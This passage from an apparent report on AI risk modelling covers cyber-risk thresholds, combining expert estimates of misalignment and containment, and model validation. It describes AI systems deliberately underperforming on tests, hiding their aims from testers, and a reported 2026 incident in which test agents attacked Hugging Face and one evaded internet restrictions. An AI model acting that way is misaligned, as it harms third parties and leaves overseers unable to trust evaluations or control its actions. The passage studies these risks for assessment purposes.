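*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* is about when a risk becomes intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds, but mostly in words rather than numbers. Microsoft's depends on whether an AI system gives attackers "meaningful uplift", and two evaluators could easily disagree about whether it does. Aviation regulators are much more exact. According to Murray and colleagues, American rules require that failures that would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

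The paper proposes using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability of crossing such a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company must not release an AI system if the chance of more than $10 billion in phishing losses within a year exceeds 5%. With the system available, that chance is 2% if email filters keep up and 12% if they don't. If the filters have a 60% chance of keeping up, the overall probability is 6%, which is too high for release. Raising the filters' chance to 80% lowers the overall probability to 4%, so the company can release the system. A capability test alone could not determine whether release is allowed, because the AI system is the same in both cases.

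SaferAI's team also uses a Bayesian network, but only to combine its estimates. SaferAI's model follows a particular kind of attack stage by stage and calculates the damage. The threshold network describes the wider situation, including defences, and leaves out most details of the attack. It is closer to what is needed to model a pathway with political steps, although its published case study is about phishing.

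*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, presents a method mainly for finding hazards. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how these interact, and include harm from incompetence as well as from skill. They trace each pathway from the system to the harm, both forwards and backwards. They follow a workbook and record their reasoning in it.

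Assessors then place each scenario's likelihood in a band spanning orders of magnitude. Bands avoid false precision where nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance, as with many political decisions. But they limit what an analyst can calculate. If an analyst multiplied the probabilities of three steps, and each could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, the result would span a factor of 1,000.

| Method | Starting point | Result | Main weakness for an AI catastrophe |
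|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | A specific actor, target and method | A distribution of annual harm | No claim for slow, cascading risks |
| *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* | A limit on acceptable risk | The probability of exceeding it | No simple way to show feedback |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | The features of an AI system | Risk bands for many scenarios | Coarse results, and potentially too many scenarios |

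A modeller can combine methods. The hazard search is good at finding routes that a list of familiar scenarios would leave out, and the modeller can then quantify the few that seem most important.

### Joining a trend and two opposed views

The following example joins a technical forecast to experts' judgements about misalignment and containment. All its numbers are invented. A trend model gives a 0.6 probability that developers will build an AI system capable of taking over. The experts disagree about the rest:

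| | Misaligned, if built | Not contained, if misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts (worried) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Half of the experts (confident) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The obvious method is to multiply the averages:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.35 = 6.3%

Keeping each view together, as in the earlier example of two experts, gives a higher figure:

Worried: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18%

Confident: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6%

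Average: 9.3%

The second answer is right if one of the two views is correct and the modeller considers them equally likely. The first is wrong at the last step, the chance of failed containment given misalignment. Misalignment is five times as likely under the worried view, so if it happens, the probability that the worried view is correct rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The chance of failed containment is then 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.1, or about 52%, instead of 35%. Multiplying the averages leaves out this update. It also combines some of the worried experts' expectations about misalignment with the confident experts' expectations about containment, a combination that no expert in the example believes.

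The sixth step of SaferAI's method avoids this, but only if each expert answers all the questions. In a pathway with political steps, AI researchers might estimate misalignment while former officials estimate containment, so no expert would have estimated both.

The modeller can then add a variable that affects both steps, such as whether AI systems can hide their aims from testers. The researchers estimate the chance of misalignment if hiding is possible and if it isn't, and the officials do the same for containment, so neither panel has to make an estimate outside its own field. If there is a 50% chance that hiding is possible and the panels' estimates match the two rows above, the total is again 9.3%.

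A sensitivity test shows which inputs deserve more work.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| Capability 0.3, or 0.9 | 4.7%, or 14.0% |
| A quarter of the experts are worried, or three-quarters | 5.0%, or 13.7% |
| Worried experts' figure for failed containment 0.3, or 0.9 | 4.8%, or 13.8% |
| Confident experts' figure for failed containment 0.05, or 0.3 | 9.2%, or 9.9% |
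| Worried experts put capability at 0.8, confident experts at 0.4 | 12.2% |
| A second, independent route with a 3% risk | 12.0% |

Refining the confident experts' estimates would achieve little here, because their view contributes only 0.3 of the 9.3 percentage points. Evidence about which view is right would be far more useful, since it could move the answer towards 18% or 0.6%. The last two rows change the structure of the model. The trend model gives everybody the same figure for capability, but the people who expect rapid progress may be the same people who expect misalignment. If so, the risk is higher even though the average for capability is still 0.6.

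The modeller should publish the 18% and the 0.6% beside the 9.3%, since the two views differ by a factor of 30.

### Checking the model before the event

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to check a model against. Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggest partial checks instead.

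Forecasts of the intermediate steps can be checked against what happens. Suppose worried experts give a 60% chance that testers will catch a leading AI system concealing its abilities within a year, while confident experts give 20%. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the event happens, the worried experts score 0.16 and the confident ones 0.64. One result is weak evidence, but fifty could show which group better understands the early part of the pathway. The final step would remain untested, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to estimates of long-term risk.

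Trials can test some steps directly. Researchers can give one group of novice hackers an AI system, leave another group without it, and compare how far each gets. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions for such trials before the results come in. They also predict, from one of their ransomware models, that once AI systems can do everything in BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data, and that companies monitoring cybercrime should be able to see the rise. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but a rise would be hard to attribute to AI because criminals' methods and AI systems both keep changing.

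Back-testing means running a model on past conditions and comparing its results with what happened. This kind of check exposed the bug in the AI 2027 forecast. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of the damage from past attacks vary widely between sources, and that public records of software vulnerabilities rarely show whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI, it will become harder to find recent attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

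Outside review can catch errors that the builders share. The workshop participants wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, with independent evaluators able to challenge or extend them. An organisation that helps a developer should not later audit that developer's work. Full publication could give attackers ideas, so many participants preferred to make general conclusions public and restrict details to trusted reviewers. They also thought developers would need legal protection when they report a danger they have not yet fixed. A precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators.

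Reviewers also need to know what the builder assumed. In the joined example, a log might include the following entries:

| Assumption | Basis | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability trend continues | Benchmark scores | Two successive AI systems far off the trend |
| Officials learn of a serious incident within days | Past cyberattacks | A developer conceals one for months |
| Tests reveal what AI systems can do | Developers' reports | An AI system deliberately does badly on a test |

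The participants broadly agreed that events like these should trigger an update, and that a fixed timetable isn't enough. The last entry in the log, AI systems performing below their real ability in tests, is the most dangerous because it would make every model that uses the test scores understate the risk at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about this, if included, would influence the result more than any other parameter.

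### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later paused part of its training. In September, after another agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause. These events bear on two early parts of the pathway: whether AI systems do harmful things that nobody intended, and how institutions respond when they do.

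To use the attack in the joined example, one has to ask how likely each group of experts would have considered it beforehand. Suppose the worried experts would have given such an incident a 60% chance and the confident ones 30%. The attack then makes the worried view twice as likely as the confident one, and the estimated risk rises:

0.6 × (2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.01) = 12.2%

The pauses are evidence too. If the worried experts gave a 40% chance that a developer would pause after such an incident, and the confident experts gave 80%, the pauses favour the confident view by two to one. The two observations cancel out, and the estimate returns to 9.3%. A commentator could make the same events sound alarming by mentioning only the attack, or reassuring by mentioning only the pauses.

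The probabilities in this update are invented, and anyone who estimated them now would already know what happened. Forecasts made in advance would be more trustworthy, which is a reason to record them for near misses as well as disasters.

The attack shows that AI agents can cause harm without a person telling them to, but not how often they do. It also leaves open whether these agents had lasting aims of their own or broke the rules to complete the task they had been given. Both count as misalignment, but estimates of how hard the next system will be to correct should depend on which it was.

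The evidence about containment is even more limited, because people found out about this attack, whereas the pathway that worries researchers most involves a system that hides what it is doing until nobody can stop it. The pauses belong on the branch for voluntary action, not the one for a government halt, and are useful evidence about one company under intense public attention. A harder test, based on Fudenberg and Koh's race model, is whether a company keeps to a slower pace when its rivals don't.

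### What remains unsettled, and what the EU requires

Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which form of model suits which risk. When two groups use different forms for the same scenario, their answers are hard to compare. Most models also treat their parameters as independent, although the abilities that help with one stage of a pathway usually help with the others. Measuring how each pair of parameters is related takes a lot of work, because n parameters have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten.

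More detail can make a model worse, because each extra parameter needs data that may not exist, and the result can look precise while depending on guesses. Many workshop participants doubted that the available evidence justified complicated models. Nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete, so the total risk estimate is often best read as a lower bound. A lower bound is acceptable for comparing safety measures but not for declaring an AI system safe, since the missing scenarios may be the ones that matter.

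The participants leaned towards keeping several imperfect models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do, instead of searching for the best one. Two models might give risks of 2% and 15%, but if better monitoring helps more than slower deployment in both, that is enough for many decisions. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same experts or benchmarks. The participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to compare the results, but noted that governments have been able to pressure that panel and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming.

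The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for systemic risk modelling. This requirement, Measure 3.3, covers the most advanced AI models and applies to developers who sign the Code. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories must both model and estimate systemic risks, including loss of control, using "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define those methods, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

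Two companies could therefore start from the same experts' estimates and report different risks. One might average the experts' estimates for each step, multiply the averages, and get 6.3%. The other might multiply each expert's own estimates first, average the products, and get 9.3%. A third might report bands instead of a single figure. To compare these results, a regulator would first have to decide how developers should treat correlated steps, how much of the range of scenarios they must cover, and who should check the result.
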